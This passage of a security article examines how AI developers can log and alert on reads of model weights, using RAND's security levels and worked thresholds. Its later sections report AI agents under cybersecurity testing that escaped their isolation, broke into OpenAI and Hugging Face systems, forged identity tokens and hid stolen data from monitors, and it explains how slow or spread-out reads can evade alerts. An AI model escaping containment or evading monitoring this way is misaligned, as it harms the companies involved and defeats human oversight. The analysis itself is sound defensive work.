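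*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, identified about 40 kinds of attack that could be used to steal weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Logging reads of a bucket helps with only some of these, but they include one of the simplest, using somebody else's credential.

### Few files and few readers

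The contracts bucket described earlier was easy to monitor because only three programs could read it. A bucket of weights often has similarly few legitimate readers. These might be the training program, the serving system, a program that tests new models and perhaps a backup program. Engineers who work on the model rarely need to download their own copy of the full weights, and a company can forbid it.

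The size of the weight files also helps defenders. Copying 2 TB at one gigabit per second, a fast office connection, takes about four and a half hours, while copying a customer list takes only seconds.

#### A thousand machines with one identity

A popular model runs on many machines that often share one role. If 1,000 serving machines restart on the same day and each loads the 2 TB weights file, the role reads 2,000 TB. A thief who uses the role's credential to download the file once adds 0.1% to that total. An alert based on how much the role reads would have to be very precise to detect the extra download.

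The owner can do better by adding up how much data each machine reads. When a machine rented from AWS uses a role, the identity field in the log normally includes the machine's own ID. A machine that has started once should have read about 2 TB, so one that has read 4 TB is worth investigating. If the thief uses the stolen credential from elsewhere, the source address will usually not match the machine's either. AWS's five-minute summaries leave out too much detail for these checks.

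Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had a related problem with shared credentials. After an earlier break-in at Spaces, its service for running AI applications, it abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation. The company said this improved traceability and auditing, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. With a shared token, a log can show which organisation read a file but not which member.

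A developer could also let a single program fetch the weights from the bucket and pass them on to the serving machines. The bucket's log would then contain one legitimate download per release, so almost any other download would stand out. But the log would not record transfers between the machines, so the developer would need another way to monitor them. This approach seems worthwhile if the machines are on a closed network, but not if many engineers can sign in to them.

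### A list of readers and a running total

An alert for a weights bucket needs two rules. The first, as for the contracts bucket, lists the permitted readers and their usual network addresses and raises an alarm if anyone else reads a file.

The second rule is for a thief who has stolen a credential that is on the list. It works like this:

1. Log reads for every bucket that holds weights, including checkpoints.
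2. Add the bytes in each entry to a running total for that identity and that model.
3. Subtract the reads that the company expects, such as 2 TB each time a serving machine starts.
4. Raise an alert when the remainder passes a limit.

The total has to run for months. Suppose a thief reads the 2 TB file at 5 GB an hour. That is 120 GB a day, and the whole file takes 400 hours, or about 17 days. The rules would respond as follows:

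| Rule | When it first raises an alert | Share already copied |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 TB in a day | Never | All of it, after 17 days |
| Running total above 1 TB | After 200 hours | 50% |
| Running total above 200 GB | After 40 hours | 10% |
| Running total above 20 GB | After 4 hours | 1% |
| Reader not on the list | At the first entry | Almost none |

A lower daily limit would catch this thief, but the thief could slow down to stay under it. At 1 GB an hour the theft takes 83 days, but a 20 GB limit on the running total still triggers an alert after 20 hours. If the total resets every month, a slow thief can avoid the limit again. With a limit of 200 GB a month, someone who took 199 GB each month would have the whole file in just over ten months.

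A thief with credentials for twenty identities could copy the whole file by reading 100 GB with each, without any of them passing 200 GB. The owner should therefore also track the total data read from each model across all identities. For monitoring the use of models, RAND similarly recommends adding up unusual activity across all of a user's sessions, and across all users at a given time.

Azure and AWS log entries usually include the number of bytes, but a Google customer would probably have to estimate the total from the number of requests. That estimate is much less reliable when a program reads a file in pieces of varying size.

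#### How much of a model is worth stealing?

The right limit depends on how much a thief needs, which may be far less than 2 TB. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight, which comes to 500 GB for a trillion weights. Many models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each answer, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, or 200 GB here.

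By that standard, an alert at a running total of 200 GB comes too late. A limit of 20 GB would leave a reasonable margin and should cause few false alarms if engineers don't normally read the files.

Compression matters more for traffic leaving the network than for the bucket's log. Someone who downloads two-byte weights straight from the bucket can't easily fetch only four bits of each. But an intruder on a machine inside the company could load the full file, which would look normal, compress it to 500 GB there, and send out the smaller copy. Only a record of the machine's outgoing traffic would reveal that transfer.

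#### A fast thief

A running total is good at detecting slow theft but leaves little time to stop a fast one. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed between machines in a data centre, copying a 2 TB weights file takes 27 minutes. CloudTrail typically delivers log entries about five minutes after the request. By then the thief would have around 375 GB, nearly a fifth of the file, and whoever was on duty would have about 20 minutes to understand the alert and respond.

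The response probably has to be automatic. On AWS, the EventBridge service can start a program when a particular logged event arrives, and that program could block the identity. This is safe for an engineer's account. But if the identity is a role that all 1,000 serving machines share, blocking it could stop new machines from starting and take the product offline. Giving each machine its own identity makes the logs tidier, but the more important benefit is that the company can cut off one machine and lose very little.

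### How long should the records last?

The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote its Recommendation 5 after Microsoft failed to establish how Storm-0558 had obtained its signing key. It covers the systems that hold such keys and other systems whose compromise would expose a provider's whole environment. The Board asks cloud providers to do three things:

- log all access to those systems and to the private keys stored in them
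- analyse the logs continuously for unauthorised activity by insiders or outsiders
- keep the logs for as long as the key is in use, and for at least two years after it expires

For some valuable kinds of log, the Board suggests at least ten years.

The recommendation doesn't mention model weights, but the analogy is good. Both are files that very few programs need to read. Copying either leaves the original untouched, so the owner doesn't notice anything missing.

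The case for logging reads of model weights is in one respect even stronger. Storm-0558 exposed its theft by using the stolen key on Microsoft's own systems, but a thief can run a stolen model on private hardware, so the owner may only be able to detect the theft when the weights are read.

Weights don't expire as keys do, so it is harder to say when the two years begin. If a company finishes a model in March 2026 and stops offering it in December 2028, the rule, read literally, would require it to keep the records until December 2030. But the weights still work after 2028, and the company may still be storing them. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It would be more sensible to keep the records for as long as the company stores the weights and wants them to stay secret, plus two years.

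Providers usually keep logs for a much shorter time than that, but cost is not an obstacle, because logging a full download of the file costs a few cents.

### What RAND and the EU ask of developers

RAND's 2024 study sorted security measures into five levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop a state that has made the theft a top priority. SL3 is for criminal gangs and insiders. RAND said that the levels were not a standard, and AI security has changed since 2024, but people in the field still use them as a common scale. The parts that bear on access to weights are roughly these:

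| Level | Access | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Only relevant staff, using hardware security keys | A record of every access in a log nobody can edit, and regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | A few central copies, which staff can use only through restricted software or on isolated machines | Automatic detection of unusual activity, with manual spot checks |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on all data leaving, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | Logs that hardware protects from editing, and an alert for any unfamiliar communication |

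Logging reads of the weights is part of SL2, the second-lowest of RAND's security levels. By that standard, a developer who keeps the default bucket settings, which leave this logging off, isn't ready to defend against opportunistic criminals.

RAND says that at SL3, even authorised staff shouldn't be able to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Several people have to approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one. If an engineer can download the file with a GetObject request, the company falls short of SL3 however good its log is.

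One way RAND suggests restricting access is a secure environment where researchers can run any code on the weights but output is limited, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size a year. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Together, those accounts could export 600 GB a year, which is 60% of a 1 TB model and far above the 1% limit. An intruder would need to control all 50 accounts to take that much, which is unlikely, but a developer who wants the 1% limit should apply it to the total output, not rely on individual quotas.

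RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights and setting an alert for when anyone opens it. Nobody has an honest reason to read the fake, although a backup program might do so by accident. RAND notes that such traps are controversial and that many experts think they don't work, but one is so easy to set up in a bucket with read logging that a developer might as well try it.

The study casts doubt on using ordinary cloud services for the most valuable models. For SL3, it recommends a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, on machines not shared with other customers. SL4 is probably not feasible with a standard cloud service, according to the study.

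The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on security for the most capable models. Its measures for developers include keeping a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, controlling access to those devices, using encryption, and raising an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use other measures that achieve the same aims.

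The register may be the most useful of these, because a company can't log reads of a copy it has forgotten. The code sets a lower standard for records than the Board does. A developer could satisfy it with a good alert on copying and still be unable to list, two years later, everyone who had read the file.

### What the laboratories have published

Anthropic has given one of the more detailed accounts of how it protects its model weights. In May 2025, when it adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, it said that two people had to authorise access to model weights and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit gives the company time to notice and block a theft. The limit also applies to copies that a thief takes from memory or a local disk, which a storage bucket's log would not record. Anthropic's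 safety policy at the time listed monitoring access to weights among the measures it expected, but did not describe the logs.

Google DeepMind's safety framework has referred to RAND's security levels since early 2025, and recommends higher levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. Aiming for SL2 or above implies keeping a record of every access, but recommending a level doesn't show that the record exists. In its August 2025 framework, xAI claimed its security was sufficient to keep determined non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models but, like Google DeepMind, gave little detail about how.

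OpenAI's most relevant recent document is its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. In the report, OpenAI promises better access protections, monitoring and alerting for its research infrastructure. Monitoring reads of model weights would fit naturally among those measures.

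The incident also adds a developer's own AI agent to the possible insider threats, since it may hold valid credentials and send thousands of requests. A list of permitted readers should specify which agents, if any, may open weights files.

No AI lab seems to have said publicly whether it logs every read of its weights, how long it keeps the entries, or whether it has an alert based on the total bytes read. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them leave out details to protect their security. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they actually do.

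#### Surely they log reads already?

A sceptic could reply that this isn't a problem for companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because they have large security teams and the setting takes minutes to change and costs little. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that the laboratories don't publish such information. If the estimate is right, most of them should already record access to their weights.

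The sceptic is probably right about the main bucket at the largest laboratories. A company that requires two people to approve access to its weights very likely also records who reads them.

AI developers may not record reads of every copy of their model weights. Each checkpoint bucket, snapshot and new type of storage needs its own logging setting, and researchers make copies when they are in a hurry. Microsoft, a major seller of security software, lacked the logs to explain how it lost one of its most sensitive keys. Capital One had the relevant log entries but didn't act on them for months.

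The reply also barely covers the many smaller companies that train or adapt models. Some of them have weights worth stealing but little or no security staff, and these companies are the most likely to have kept the default logging settings.

### Can the provider's own staff read the weights?

A customer's log normally covers requests that come through the provider's API. A provider employee who reached the data by an internal route might not appear in it. Encryption helps less if the provider also holds the key, because the provider's systems have to decrypt the file to serve it.

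The three big providers handle access by their own staff differently. Google offers Access Transparency, a separate log that records what its staff do with a customer's content and why. The customer has to enable it, and it has exceptions, such as when the law forbids Google to tell the customer. Microsoft offers Customer Lockbox, which lets customers approve or reject staff requests for access. AWS relies more on prevention, and says its current machines are designed so that its staff cannot read a customer's memory. Only Google's product resembles the record of staff access that the Board wanted.

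The question matters especially for AI companies because some rent machines from competitors. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's cloud, and Google develops rival models. There is no public evidence that a provider has looked at a customer's weights, and a provider caught doing so would suffer enormous commercial damage.

Some weights are also stored in accounts that the developer doesn't control. Amazon Bedrock lets AWS customers use models from several developers. According to AWS's documentation, AWS copies each model into accounts that the Bedrock team runs and the developer can't access. The developer therefore can't turn on read logging there and depends on AWS to monitor those copies. AWS's list of data events includes Bedrock models, but those events record customers' requests to models, not reads of the weights file.

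### Hugging Face and the July 2026 break-in

Many companies keep private models on Hugging Face instead of in their own buckets. Hugging Face includes a customer audit log in its paid plans for organisations. According to its documentation, the log records changes to membership, repository settings and billing. File downloads don't seem to be logged. If they aren't, customers are in much the same position as AWS customers with default settings, except that they can't turn on download logging.

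Hugging Face counts downloads to measure popularity, not for security. To avoid counting one download several times, it counts requests for a particular small file, often the one that describes the model's structure. Someone who fetched only the large weights files might not change the count, and the count doesn't show who downloaded the model.

Hugging Face's own investigators have more records than its customers do. They needed those records in July 2026 because OpenAI's agents had entered the company's systems through its dataset-processing software. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

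The owner of a model can detect tampering without a log by comparing the weights file's hash with an earlier one. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the owner needs a log to detect that someone has read the weights. This hardly matters for public models, which anyone may download, but an intruder can steal a customer's private model just by reading its weights.

Hugging Face published a much fuller account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company confirmed access to five datasets with solutions to two sets of hacking challenges, ExploitGym and CyberGym. It also found that the agents had read an internal database but not changed it. It listed customer-facing models as unaffected and concluded that no customer or partner data was involved. noze does not name any model file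 that the agents read.

That is reassuring, but neither the first disclosure nor noze's summary says whether Hugging Face had a complete log of reads of private model files. Noze cites network flow logs as evidence against large-scale copying. These are good evidence that nobody took hundreds of gigabytes, but weaker evidence that nobody took one of the many models that are only a few gigabytes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions more generally that finding no bulk extraction in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't prove that nothing was taken.

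The agents' methods would also have tested the alert described above. They used the credentials of Hugging Face's own machines, and later stole a signing key and made valid identity tokens for themselves. A list of permitted readers can't stop someone who can impersonate any reader on it. A running total of data read might still have worked, because copying a file takes the same amount of reading under any identity, but the agents could have spread their reads over many identities, which only a total for each file would have caught.

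The agents' outgoing traffic was also hard to recognise. They sent data through public websites and hid compressed pieces in datasets on Hugging Face itself. Investigators found only a quarter of the stolen secrets when they first searched the logs. They found the rest after working out how the agents had scrambled the data.

Hugging Face says its automatic detection system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. According to noze, the later report was more critical and found that several security tools had produced signals, but nobody had given them a high enough priority or connected them during the attack. The agents' activity lasted four and a half days from their first step outside OpenAI's test environment. At 5 GB an hour, someone could copy about 540 GB in that time, slightly more than the size of a four-bit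 version of the trillion-weight model.
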